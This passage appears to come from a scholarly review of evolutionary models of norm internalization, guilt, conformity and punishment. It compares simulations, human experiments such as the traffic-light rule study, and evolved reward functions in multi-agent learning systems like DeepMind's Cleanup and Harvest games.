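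Dividing a population into groups can produce assortment. If members of a rare type meet their own kind a quarter of the time, each unit a member contributes returns 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 to her type. Selection then favours a contribution of 0.5, because beyond that point another unit lowers her payoff by more than 0.5. Guilt of 0.5 produces this contribution, provided the norm requires at least that much. Without assortment her type gets nothing back, so selection reduces her contribution to zero by weakening either the guilt or the norm.

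Now suppose the norm requires a fixed contribution of 1, and an outside authority fines people 0.3 for each unit they fall short. The agent contributes 0.8, of which 0.3 is due to the fine and 0.5 to guilt. Selection still favours guilt of 0.5, because the fine raises the most profitable contribution and the actual contribution by the same amount. If the norm required only 0.3, the fine alone would secure full compliance and guilt would make no difference. In this example, enforcement replaces guilt only when it is strong enough to secure full compliance by itself.

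Drawing on Akçay and Van Cleve's work, Kido and Takezawa also suggest that a social order based on punishment may be more stable once people have internalized the punishments. Internalization would help most where punishers can't see what people do.

### When half of what people do goes unseen

In the model in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, every agent has a different chance of being seen in each round, anywhere from 0 to 1, and knows what it is. On average, half of all actions go unobserved. The group multiplies its members' contributions and shares the proceeds among everyone it hasn't caught free riding. The others give up nothing by excluding free riders, so there is no need to explain why anyone punishes.

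An agent contributes when

p × share ≥ (1 − a) × c,

where p is the chance that others see her, c is the cost of contributing, and a is her propensity to cooperate. With a = 0 she contributes only if she expects to lose at least as much through exclusion. With a = 1 she contributes even when nobody can see her.

Suppose c is 1, contributions are multiplied by 3.5, and everyone contributes, so each share is 3.5. A selfish agent then contributes whenever p is at least 1/3.5, or about 0.29, which happens 71 per cent of the time. If the share falls to 0.5, she never contributes, because even certain exclusion would take only 0.5 from her, which is less than c.

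Internalizers in this model are conformists. Their propensity to contribute rises towards 1 while most of their group contributes and falls towards 0 while most don't. Other agents either adjust their propensity to whatever gives them the highest payoff or never change it. Internalizers begin as 2 per cent of the population, and their numbers then depend on selection within and between groups. The model has two settings. In one, 60 groups of 35 agents sometimes fight, and in the other, groups forage and spread across a grid. About half of all agents die in a group other than the one they were born in.

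On average, internalizers made up between almost none and a third of the population, depending on the ratio of benefits to costs. They did best when cooperation was rare, because they then free rode like everyone else. For example, when groups fought and the ratio was 3, internalizers drifted up to about a third of the population without making it more cooperative.

Internalizers become less common when they start to cooperate. In the fully cooperative group above, a selfish agent free rides in the 29 per cent of rounds when she is least likely to be seen. Each time, she saves 1 and loses an average of 0.5 through exclusion, so she gains about 0.14 per round when averaged over all rounds. An internalizer with a = 1 passes up this gain, so her type declines. As internalizers become scarce, cooperation eventually falls too. The remaining internalizers then stop cooperating, and their numbers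 recover. In the 2017 model, by contrast, internalization stayed roughly steady once it had evolved.

Even so, a small number of internalizers greatly increased cooperation. The study compared these populations with others that began with 2 per cent unconditional cooperators. At moderate ratios of benefit to cost, internalizers usually at least doubled cooperation beyond what agents' mistakes alone would produce. Their effect was greatest when they averaged about 10 per cent of the population, and most of the extra cooperation came from other agents. When internalizers contribute, the share grows, so selfish agents have more to lose if others catch them.

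Internalizers also push groups to extremes, since they follow whatever the majority does. This helps competition between groups, which depends on differences between them. In the setting with fighting groups, mostly cooperative groups stayed that way 96 per cent of the time if more than a fifth of their members were internalizers, and 76 per cent otherwise. On the grid, internalizers also helped populations recover from long periods of low cooperation. If a population was in such a period, the chance that the period lasted more than 3,000 rounds was 33 per cent without internalizers and 3 per cent with them.

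An internalizer with a = 1 would carry her empty bottle even on a deserted street, which the punished agents of the 2017 model never have to do. But she carries it only if her neighbours carry theirs, and once all of them do, selection reduces the number of people like her.

### Rules and examples

Someone who internalizes an injunctive norm places the same value on contributing whether or not anyone else contributes. The first person to do so can therefore contribute when her neighbours don't, which can start a change in the group's behaviour but also lets them exploit her. If she internalizes a descriptive norm instead, she values doing what others do, so among free riders she free rides too and avoids exploitation without changing the group's behaviour.

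Kido and Takezawa combine an injunctive norm and conformity in one model. Each agent inherits a weight η on the norm, which assigns value to contributing and punishing, and a separate weight δ on doing what other group members did in the previous round. The material payoff gets the remaining weight, (1 − η)(1 − δ). They ran the model for 121 combinations of norm values, with and without conformity.

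When both weights started near zero, δ stayed very small, and cooperation evolved under much the same norm values as without conformity. Cooperation still did not evolve when the norm's value for contributing was too high, as with values of 1 for contributing and 0.5 for punishing.

Kido and Takezawa then supposed that conformity had already evolved for other purposes, such as learning what to eat in a changing environment. Biologists call the reuse of such a trait exaptation. In these simulations δ started at about 0.3 on average, while η still started near zero.

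Conformity could now amplify initial differences between groups. If each agent chooses its first action at random, with equal chances of contributing and free riding, a group of 16 has a 40 per cent chance of starting with a majority of contributors and about the same chance of starting with a majority of free riders. Conformists then push each group further in the direction it started, and competition between groups favours those where contributing became common.

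About 60 per cent of agents contributed even when the injunctive norm had no value. With values of 1 and 0.5, where cooperation had failed before, more than 70 per cent contributed and average η reached about 0.26.

The final populations fell into two types. In one, conformity was strong (average δ of 0.43) and about 10 per cent of agents punished. In the other, 48 per cent punished, and δ had fallen to 0.14. Cooperation was higher and more stable in the second type. Conformist cooperation is fragile because the norm weakens whenever a few people stop contributing.

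Populations often shifted from relying on conformity to relying on punishment. In a typical run with values of 1 and 0.5, conformity produced cooperative groups within 300 generations. Cooperation then fell to about half between generations 1,000 and 2,000, while groups that relied on punishment began to appear. Around generation 2,000, η and punishment rose sharply, and by generation 2,500 conformity had almost disappeared. Conformity had kept groups different from each other long enough for selection to favour agents who internalized punishing.

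This depends on conformity being strong at the start. Kido and Takezawa give conformity (δ) a higher initial value but no continuing benefit outside the collective action. If conformity were still useful for choosing food or tools, selection might not remove it, and the later stages could look different.

*Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* argues against exaptation that people can often recognize a costly sacrifice and decline to copy it, which is much the same objection that was raised against docility. For this reason, internalizers in its model get no outside benefit from conforming.

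The result also depends on how children acquire their first actions. When children in Kido and Takezawa's model copied their parents instead of choosing at random, conformity hindered cooperation. Once free riding was common, nearly every group started each generation free riding, and conformity kept them doing so.

### Beliefs that change

Conformists in these models copy what others do, but people also respond to what others say is right. Gavrilets and colleagues trace this idea to an early model by the economist George Akerlof, in which breaking a norm does more damage to a person's reputation when more people believe in the norm. People may then obey a norm they privately reject, and a norm that lowers everyone's payoff can persist. But models with norm-utility functions usually assume that each person's own idea of what is right doesn't change.

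*Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* lets actions, beliefs and the internalization weight all evolve. Two neighbours share a driveway blocked by snow. Clearing it takes a total effort of c and is worth b to each of them. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that neighbour gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing. When c is less than b, each neighbour does better by shovelling if the other won't, and the game is called the snowdrift game. When c is between b and 2b, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

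Each player also says whether shovelling is the right thing to do. She gets satisfaction, worth at most 1, from coherence and conformity. Coherence means acting on her stated belief. Conformity means that her stated belief matches what other people say (under an injunctive norm) or do (under a descriptive norm). The mix of coherence and conformity can also evolve.

When the model holds η fixed and lets this mix evolve, the two kinds of norm again have different effects. Under an injunctive norm, people can agree with each other while doing whatever gives them the highest material payoff, because voicing an opinion doesn't lower that payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population can settle into a state where everyone praises shovelling but nobody does it. Under a descriptive norm, if η isn't too high, the population can split into two groups. The larger group values coherence, so its members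 praise shovelling and do it. The smaller group values conformity, so its members praise shovelling to match what the majority does, but don't shovel themselves.

The results for η depend on the unusual assumption that players copy others who have higher total utility, which includes the satisfaction of following the norm. In the indirect evolutionary approach, success is measured by material payoffs.

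Because η is the norm's share of total utility, a slightly higher η raises the total whenever satisfaction is greater than the payoff. This gives the conditions for a full weight on the norm. If everyone shovels and believes in it, satisfaction is 1 and the payoff is b − c/2, so η rises to 1 when b − c/2 is less than 1. If nobody shovels and everyone says that is right, satisfaction is again 1 and the payoff is 0, so η always rises to 1. The complete set of stable states is:

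| Stable state | Weight η | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate and believe in it | 1 | b − c/2 is below 1 |
| All defect and believe in it | 1 | Any payoffs |
| All state the same belief but act as materialists would | 1 | Only conformity gives satisfaction, and it gives more than the game pays |
| All act as materialists | 0 | Snowdrift game with large payoffs |
| Two groups, one cooperating and one defecting | Near 1 and near 0 | Snowdrift game with intermediate payoffs |

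Giving a norm full weight therefore needn't mean cooperating, since the norm can be to leave the snow alone. The condition for full cooperation also protects only against small changes. Someone who abandoned the norm entirely and let the others shovel would get b, so full cooperation can withstand her only if b is below 1.

The share of cooperators in the split population depends heavily on counting satisfaction as success. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, about 65 per cent of players cooperated and had weights near 1, while 34 per cent defected and had weights near 0. These shares are close to the expected split, in which two thirds cooperate and both types have equal utility. Fully committed cooperators have a utility of 1 whatever their material payoff, while a defector's utility is 1.5 times the share of cooperators. The cooperators' average material payoff is lower, at 0.83 against 1 for the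 defectors. If players instead copied others with high material payoffs, the share of cooperators would fall to a half, where both types have a payoff of 0.75, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would fall to zero.

The scale of the payoffs matters for the same reason. If b and c both double, the game is the same, but the satisfaction from following a norm is worth half as much relative to the payoffs. In simulations that started with full cooperation and gradually raised b and c, cooperation and cultural tightness (the degree to which people share a belief and act on it) both fell.

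This is a plausible account of how values spread if people imitate neighbours who seem content. But it doesn't explain how a disposition that lowers material payoff could survive selection on fitness.

### The five models compared

The results for η below are not all on the same scale. Lozano and colleagues report average weights, as do Kido and Takezawa. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* counts internalizers, whose behavior changes with their group. Akçay and Van Cleve measure the motive as guilt.

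| Model | What agents inherit or copy | Who sets the norm | Sanction | Group structure | Outcome for η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lozano and colleagues | Weight η | The modeller | None, but stronger members rob weaker ones | Competing groups of 8 to 24, half the young move | Very low with unlimited rank; about 0.4 with limited rank in groups of eight, lower in groups of 24 |
| Akçay and Van Cleve | Tendency to feel guilt | The norm evolves with guilt | Versions with and without outside enforcement | Population divided into groups | Guilt can evolve in both versions |
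| *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* | Propensity to cooperate and a way of adjusting it | The majority of the group | Exclusion from the benefit, if others see the free rider | Competing groups, about half of agents die outside their birth group | Internalizers are a minority, from near zero to a third |
| Kido and Takezawa | Weight η and conformity weight δ | The modeller (injunctive) and the group (descriptive) | Punishment by other members | Competing groups of 16, half the members move | 0.2 to 0.4 where punishing has enough value; conformity at the start widens the conditions |
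| *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* | Actions, beliefs and weight η, copied from players with higher utility | Other players' words and actions, and one's own belief | None | One population of 100, random pairs | 1, 0, or a split between the two, depending on payoffs |

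## What evidence on humans says about the models

The models predict that people living under the same norm today will differ in how much weight they give it, because most of the simulated populations ended up with a mixture of weights. They also predict that some people will comply when nobody can see them, that internalization will be stronger where communities enforce their norms, and that some people will punish norm-breakers even when this lowers their own payoff.

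Experiments can test these expectations, but they can't measure how such behaviour affected fitness in the distant past. A disposition that evolves through selection on genes in a model could also come from upbringing in people.

### Waiting at a red light

In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) asked people to guide a stick figure past five red lights on a computer screen. Each participant started with €8 and lost €0.08 a second. Each light turned green after five seconds, but participants could walk on immediately, so waiting at all five reduced their earnings by about €2. Nobody else gained or lost from their waiting, and there was no penalty for walking through a red light. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green.

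Of the 552 people who read this rule, 62.5 per cent waited at every light. Another 48 people read only that the lights would change after five seconds, and 12.5 per cent of them waited. The stated rule, rather than habit from real traffic, therefore explains most of the waiting.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov use waiting time to measure a person's sensitivity to norms, which plays the same part in their utility function as η/(1 − η) does in the basic norm-utility function. To test whether waiting time predicted cooperation, they had some participants play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 50 tokens a round, and every token she contributed gave each group member half a token. Without telling the players, the researchers divided each set of eight into two groups, one with the four who had waited longest and one with the other four.

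| Group | Share contributed in round 1 | Share contributed in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Waited longest | 58% | 64% |
| Waited least | 58% | 29% |
| Unsorted | 60% | 41–43% |

At these rates, the average player in a rule-following group earned 82 tokens in the last round, compared with 64.5 in a rule-breaking group. This is the advantage that assortment gives internalizers in the evolutionary models. In unsorted groups, people who had waited longer contributed no more than anyone else, though weak evidence suggested that they responded more to others' contributions. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov infer that the norm is to cooperate as long as others do. The internalizer who felt guilty only about exploiting cooperators behaved the same way.

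*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) is a larger study of why people wait. It reports experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them recruited online in the United States between 2014 and 2018. Its version of the task had one light, which stayed red for 12 seconds while a starting sum of $1 shrank by a twentieth each second. People who waited gave up 48 per cent of what they could have earned.

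In the basic task, 70 per cent of participants waited. The share fell to 58 per cent when participants first answered questions about how waiting would affect their earnings. The lower figure is better evidence that people were willing to give up money, since those participants knew what they were losing. In an abstract version without a traffic light, about 60 per cent waited.

Gächter and colleagues then asked people what they would do if various shares of other participants followed the rule. Twenty per cent would wait however few others did, 34 per cent would never wait, and 31 per cent would wait once enough others did. The rest showed no consistent pattern. The first group resembles the woman who carries her bottle home through a crowd that litters, while the third is more like the conformist internalizers in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*. A population seems to contain both, along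 with many people who have no attachment to the rule.

Further experiments added a charity donation that participants cancelled by breaking the rule, and then a risk of losing all their earnings as well:

| Condition | Waited | Would wait whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55% | 27% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation | 61% | 39% |
| Donation, and a 10% risk of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
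| Donation, and a 90% risk of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

The 57 per cent in the last row doesn't show that enforcement strengthens internalization. With a 90 per cent risk, a person who breaks the rule keeps a tenth of her earnings on average, while one who waits keeps about half. A selfish person would therefore wait too, whatever others did.

The basic norm-utility function accounts for the small effect of the weaker sanction. If payoffs are shares of what a rule-breaker earns and the norm value v is 1, a 10 per cent risk of punishment lowers the weight η needed for compliance only from 0.32 to 0.28, so it should change few people's behaviour. The function also predicts that the stronger sanction will make everyone comply, even people who give the norm no weight (η = 0), but 22 per cent still broke the rule. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some were gambling, some expected others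 to break the rule, and some were defiant.

Both teams accept that people may wait because an experimenter told them to, and argue that responding to such demands is what they want to measure. But participants had read the rule only minutes earlier, so they can't have internalized it. The task measures a general readiness to follow rules, which is closer to Simon's docility than to a weight on one long-established norm. Giving up a dollar or two also doesn't show that people would make the much larger sacrifices that some of the models require.

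### Personal norms against payoffs

Experiments that last for weeks can measure people's own ideas of what is right. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, analysed four such experiments in China and Spain. Each day, 150 participants played one round in newly mixed groups of six. They also reported what they thought was right, what they thought others believed was right, and what they expected others to do.

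In one of the games, players extract resources from a common pool. If all six pursue their own payoff, each extracts 12/7 of the amount that would be best for the group, or about 1.7 times as much. The researchers model a player's choice as a weighted average:

extraction = B₀ × most profitable amount + B₁ × amount she thinks right + B₂ × amount she thinks others consider right + B₃ × amount she expects others to take.

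A fifth term covers messages from an authority. Suppose the four amounts are 12, 7, 8 and 10, and the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. She takes 1.2 + 2.8 + 1.6 + 3.0 = 8.6, which is closer to her idea of what is right than to the most profitable amount.

Across the experiments, material payoff had the smallest weight and personal norms tended to have the largest. The weights differed between individuals, as the evolutionary models predict. In the other game, players contribute to prevent a disaster that could wipe out everyone's money. Contributing a fair share can be profitable in that game if others do the same, so the common pool is a better test of whether people give up payoff for a norm.

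*Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs*, an earlier study, reports a 35-day experiment in Spain with the common-pool game. Personal norms and the expected behaviour of others had the most influence. When participants received messages promoting restraint, personal norms had less influence and conformity had more. An authority that promotes a norm may therefore increase compliance partly by making people more attentive to each other.

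A person may also state a norm to justify what she has already done. The model allows for this by letting beliefs move towards past actions. If someone thinks taking 7 is right but takes 9, and her belief moves a fifth of the way towards her action, she will think 7.4 is right the next day.

Even a large weight on personal norms wouldn't show where those norms came from. Gavrilets and colleagues list several possible sources, including learning, the internalization of social norms, and selection among related individuals. Their results support utility functions with a moral term, but don't favour Gintis's gene over Alger and Weibull's inherited morality.

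### Enforcement and punishment

If people evolved to adopt whatever norm their community enforces, children in different societies should acquire different norms in similar ways. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) studied eight societies in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. People's judgments of what was right predicted how generously adults in their society behaved. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly in all eight, and differences in generosity between societies emerged in middle childhood, as this responsiveness grew.

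These results fit the norm-psychology hypothesis, but they don't test whether enforcement strengthens internalization. A direct test would compare how people behave when unobserved in communities that enforce a norm strictly and in communities that enforce the same norm loosely. Even a clear difference could come from learning within a lifetime rather than from selection.

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, a costly punishment that leaves both with nothing. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that people who had waited longer at the lights demanded higher minimum offers, though the difference was statistically significant only for some ways of dividing rule-followers from rule-breakers. This modestly supports models in which the same weight η makes people both comply and punish.

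People also punish on behalf of others. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) describes a study of 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. Children began to punish selfishness towards other people in middle childhood, at similar ages across the societies.

Adults may be much less likely outside experiments to accept a loss in order to punish someone for wronging others. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), a review of the evidence, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes reports that people in Western populations seldom do this when nobody is watching. In small-scale societies, people rarely accept such a loss unless the offender has seriously harmed them or their relatives. Experimental games may exaggerate the motive to punish because participants want to impress the experimenter.

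This evidence counts more against the idea that people have a general urge to enforce norms than against Gavrilets and Richerson's 2017 model. In that model, free riders harm the punishers too, so the relevant measure is how often people punish offences that affect them.

### Heyes's challenge

Heyes accepts that norms are essential to human cooperation but doubts that people genetically inherit a special mental system for them. In her account, young children follow norms through the same kinds of learning that they and other animals use for other purposes. Later, conversation and instruction teach them to think explicitly about what is required or forbidden. She calls this culturally inherited skill a cognitive gadget and compares it to reading, which is important in many societies but too recent to have its own innate mechanism.

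A motive to follow a norm for its own sake could develop in this way. Heyes describes a Victorian child who learns to stand when an adult enters the room. At first she stands because adults smile at her. After many repetitions, the feeling of standing up becomes rewarding in itself, and she no longer needs the smiles. Enforcement during childhood could thus lead adults to comply even when unobserved, without any selection for a higher η. Heyes suggests that people also learn emotions such as guilt and shame from others.

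The genetic changes in her account are small and general, such as greater attention to faces and greater sensitivity to social rewards. Henrich and Boyd's argument could apply to these changes. A gene that made people care more about approval would also reduce their mistakes in following punished norms, so the same small gain in payoff would favour it.

Norm-psychology theorists base their case on the facts that all known societies have norms, that children respond to norms early, and that people follow norms without an obvious reward. House and colleagues interpreted the similar development across their eight societies as evidence of a universal psychology for responding to norms. Heyes later answered this kind of argument by pointing out that societies facing similar problems could arrive at similar ways of teaching children, and that children get a great deal of information from play and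 from adults' remarks.

Heyes also cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to something else. This is hard to explain if a special mechanism stores only rules about what people ought to do. It is easier to explain in the version that Chudek and colleagues describe, in which people infer rules partly from what others do. Heyes replies that if the explanation is a general tendency to copy the majority, the mechanism is no longer specific to norms.

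Heyes argues that cultural selection shapes cognitive gadgets, because some ways of thinking spread through teaching and imitation more successfully than others. If the capacity to internalize norms is one of these gadgets, Gintis's allele for internalization need not exist, but cultural selection could still produce internalizers. Rare internalizers would also face a smaller obstacle than in Gintis's model, because a teacher could pass the capacity to many people outside the family.

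### Punishment that pays for itself

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) challenges a different part of the theory. Its simulated agents inherit separate probabilities of cooperating and of punishing free riders. They have no norm to internalize, and groups don't compete. A free rider remembers which agents have punished it and cooperates whenever one of them is present. Agents belong to several overlapping groups, so they keep meeting agents they haven't yet punished.

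In this model, an agent can gain from punishing a free rider who then starts to contribute. Suppose that punishing lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, and each later contribution from the free rider raises it by 0.25. One contribution more than makes up for the loss, and after five the punisher is 1.05 ahead. The free rider has a reason to start contributing if another punishment would lower her own payoff more than contributing would. Gavrilets and Richerson's short-sighted agents, by contrast, punish only because of the norm.

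Krasnow and colleagues found that both cooperation and punishment evolved easily through selection on individuals, even in sizeable groups. Boyd and Richerson had found in 1992 that punishers, cooperators who don't punish, and free riders could coexist if punishers eventually recouped what they lost by punishing. Krasnow and colleagues say later modellers mostly neglected this result. Punishers in that model still make sacrifices for improvements that others enjoy, but their own share of the benefit can be large enough to keep them from disappearing.

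People mostly punish those who harm them or their relatives, which fits this account well, but experiments on hidden punishment fit it less well. Heyes describes a study in which adults gave up money to punish people who would never know they had been punished. Such punishment can't induce anyone to cooperate, though it could still come from an anger that evolved because it usually changed how others behaved.

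The larger gap concerns arbitrary norms. Krasnow and colleagues' model doesn't allow agents to punish cooperators, so it can't produce a norm of punishing people for eating on a fast day. It also covers only contributions to a shared benefit, while most participants in the traffic-light experiments followed a rule that benefited nobody. The model may explain much of human cooperation and still leave open why people follow useless rules when they are alone.

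### Observations that would separate the accounts

Suppose a woman leaves a village that punishes people for eating on fast days and moves to a city where nobody has heard of the custom. She should soon start eating on those days if she fears only the villagers who used to punish her, but keep fasting in private if she has internalized the norm. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* (Kish Bar-On and Lamm, 2023) discusses a third possibility from social identity theory, in which people follow norms to confirm that they belong to a group. The woman would then give up fasting once she thought of herself as a city-dweller, but might continue if she still identified with the village.

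The fact that someone fasts in private wouldn't by itself show whether she inherited the capacity to internalize norms genetically or acquired it as a child. Heyes proposes comparing children's abilities with the information available to them. If children understood norms before their surroundings could have taught them, this would be evidence for an innate mechanism. If they had ample information, and their understanding developed earlier where adults talked more about right and wrong, this would favour cultural inheritance.

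House and colleagues found similar development across eight societies, which could support either account. This would be strong evidence for an innate mechanism only if children in those societies received very different amounts of instruction, or too little to learn from. A decisive study would have to record what children hear and see about norms from infancy, and when they begin to follow new ones.

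## Evolved reward functions in learning agents, 1991 to 2025

Researchers can rerun the evolution of artificial agents with different rules about who meets whom, which nobody can do with human evolution. Such agents often learn by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring more reward, a number the program computes after each step. The reward can differ from the agent's score in the task, in which case the reward corresponds to utility and the score to material payoff.

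The indirect evolutionary approach becomes an algorithm with two loops. In the inner loop, agents with fixed reward functions act and learn together. In the outer loop, the program adds up each agent's task score, ignoring its internal reward, and copies the reward functions of high scorers with small random changes. Learning replaces the economists' step of solving for the Nash equilibria of each encounter. Researchers can therefore study games that are too complicated to solve, but the agents may learn badly or settle far from any equilibrium.

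### Why a reward can differ from fitness

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. They found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), Batali and Grundy argued that an animal can't learn anything useful without an innate system for evaluating its actions, such as pain, and that this system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

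Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the outer loop a formal definition. Suppose an agent learns from a reward function r in a range of environments. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r whose learners have the highest average fitness.

The best reward function for an agent can differ from fitness itself because real learners are limited. As in Gintis's example of thrift, an agent that plans only a few days ahead may survive the winter only if it finds storing grain rewarding. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) claim more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed internal rewards help agents that have such limits.

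In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis doubt that valuing something for its own sake is a sharp category. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them. On this view, selection can produce both a reward for eating and a reward for carrying litter home, though the second serves fitness less directly.

The definition of r* is enough when a single agent acts alone in its environment. When several agents learn together, each one's best reward function depends on what the others' functions lead them to do, and the free-rider problem returns.

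### Cleanup and Harvest

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) ran both loops at the AI company DeepMind. Their agents played two games on a grid in groups of five, for 1,000 steps at a time, and earned one point for each apple they collected.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and past a certain point they stop growing. Each game of Cleanup starts with no apples, so an agent has to leave the field and clean, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can "tag" another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the tagger.

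The population had 50 agents. Each had a policy network, which chose its actions, and in most versions a very small reward network, which added an internal reward to the points from the game. The reward network took as input running totals of what each of the five players had recently earned. In the version that worked best, a player's total shrank by 2.5 per cent each step, so an apple counted for half as much after about 27 steps. Evolution set the weights on these totals, so other players' success could raise an agent's internal reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

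Selection in the outer loop depended only on points. Agents that scored well passed on their policy networks, including what they had learned, which is unlike biological inheritance. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of organising the reward networks and the groups:

| Groups | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 points for the whole group | About 400 |
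| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Similar agents together | None | No better | No better |
| Similar agents together | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by all five players | Very high | Very high |

A group in Harvest scores 400 points when everyone picks apples as fast as possible and destroys the orchard. The two successful arrangements did about as well as an earlier DeepMind system in which researchers hand-coded an aversion to inequality into the reward.

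The program grouped similar agents by ranking them on how cooperative they had recently been and putting neighbours in the ranking together. In Cleanup, the measure was time spent cleaning. In Harvest, it was how far an agent's score fell below the average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples also counted as cooperative.

### Why random groups fail

A simplified version of Cleanup shows the effect of the groupings. Suppose an agent that cleans picks 30 fewer apples, but its cleaning produces 100 more, which the five players share equally. The cleaner gets 20 of these, so it ends up with 10 fewer apples than if it had not cleaned.

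If 10 of the 50 agents clean and groups form at random, a cleaner has an average of 0.73 other cleaners in its group and a non-cleaner has 0.82, because a cleaner can't be its own partner. Cleaners therefore gain about 4.7 apples each and non-cleaners about 16.3, so a reward function that leads an agent to clean becomes rarer. The theorems on hidden preferences and random encounters predict this, because players can't see what another agent's reward network rewards.

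If the program instead sorts agents by how much they clean, the ten cleaners form two groups of their own and gain 70 apples each, while everyone else gains nothing. Even if there were only two cleaners, they would gain more than the average for the other agents. They would gain 10 apples each, while the other 48 agents would gain an average of 2.5, mostly because three of them would be in the cleaners' group.

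The theorems don't fully explain the failure in random groups. They rule out cleaning that lowers an agent's payoff, but tagging idlers could make cleaning profitable, since a fine of 50 is more than the 30 apples a cleaner gives up in the example. A group that fined idlers might therefore be in equilibrium even if every agent was selfish. The agents in Cleanup did little tagging and evidently didn't learn to enforce cleaning this way.

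Sorting also failed when agents had no reward networks. Each agent then learned only from its own points, so it presumably kept returning to the apple field, whoever its partners were. Cooperation needed both a reward that could make cleaning attractive and a grouping that let agents with that reward benefit from it.

The sorting depends on a signal of cooperation that agents can't fake, because the program measures it for them. This leaves out the problem of mimicry, which Samuelson considered central. Wang and colleagues note that learning agents can't normally observe such honest signals, and they designed the shared reward network to work without them.

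In that version, the program drew five policy networks at random for each game and gave them all the same reward network. It selected policy networks by the individual player's points and reward networks by the whole group's points. In the simplified example, a reward network scores 350 if it makes all five players clean and 0 if it makes none of them clean. A rare reward network is not at a disadvantage, because every player in the game has the same one.

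The program imposes complete assortment (σ = 1 in Alger and Weibull's terms) by giving every agent in a group the same reward network. A free rider with a different reward function can never join a group of cleaners, so selection within groups doesn't work against cooperative rewards as it does in Gavrilets and Richerson's model. The experiment therefore shows that selection for group success can find a cooperative reward function, but not that such a function could survive competition from selfish ones inside the group. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups holding it do well. The comparison fits best where everyone adopts the norm, or where a developer installs the same reward in every agent.

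Different reward functions evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights was close to zero, and Wang and colleagues think agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to respond when others took too many apples. Both functions depend on how much reward other players get rather than on whether anyone followed a rule, so they are closer to altruism than to an internalized norm.

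### Moods under punishment

In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) tried to evolve social preferences through selection among individuals, without sorting agents into groups. Each simulation starts with 100 agents eating from one shared store of food. An agent loses 0.1 units of energy a round, dies if its energy falls below zero, and splits into two when it has more than 10 units. The store gains 10 units a round on average, enough to feed about 100 agents if nothing is wasted.

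The agents don't learn, so this isn't a full two-loop model. Each has a mood, a number that rises and falls with events such as hunger, injury from punishment and recent gains in energy:

new mood = (old mood + α × weighted sum of events) × β

amount eaten = usual amount + w × mood.

Selection acts on all the weights, including the size and sign of w. Suppose an agent usually eats 0.5 and its mood falls to −1 after it loses energy. It then eats 0.3 if w = 0.2 and 0.7 if w = −0.2.

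When agents only competed for food, they evolved to eat more after losing energy. Their populations grew while food was plentiful and collapsed when it ran short. In the other condition, agents could punish those who ate more than a threshold, and each punisher's threshold also evolved. These agents evolved to eat less when they were losing energy. Anagnou and colleagues describe this as a social preference that emerged from individual selection alone.

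Punishment makes this response profitable. Each agent checks what the previous ten agents ate, and each punishment takes 0.6 units from the offender. If five agents punish a large meal, the eater loses 3 units, enough energy for 30 rounds. Eating less after such a loss is in the agent's own interest, so here the mood works like a fear of sanctions. It is closer to internalization when an agent that mostly responds to falling energy also eats less because food is short, even though nobody has punished it and eating less lowers its payoff.

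The punishers are harder to explain. Each punishment takes only 0.06 units from the punisher, but an agent with a very high threshold for punishing would avoid even that loss. Evolution can change when agents punish, but not the damage or the punisher's loss. In a small enough population, punishing could give an agent an advantage because it weakens rivals. The punisher loses 0.06 units while the others lose 0.6 between them, so it loses less than the average rival if there are fewer than 11 agents. Populations with a lot of punishment did remain very small, though Anagnou and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

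Many populations also died out. The table below shows how the damage per punishment affected survival. The last column gives the correlation across populations between the effect of energy gains on mood and the effect of mood on eating. A high value means agents eat less when they lose energy.

| Damage per punishment | Populations surviving, out of 1,000 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 782 | 0.09 |
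| 0.2 | 688 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 340 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 (used in the main results) | 187 | 0.65 |
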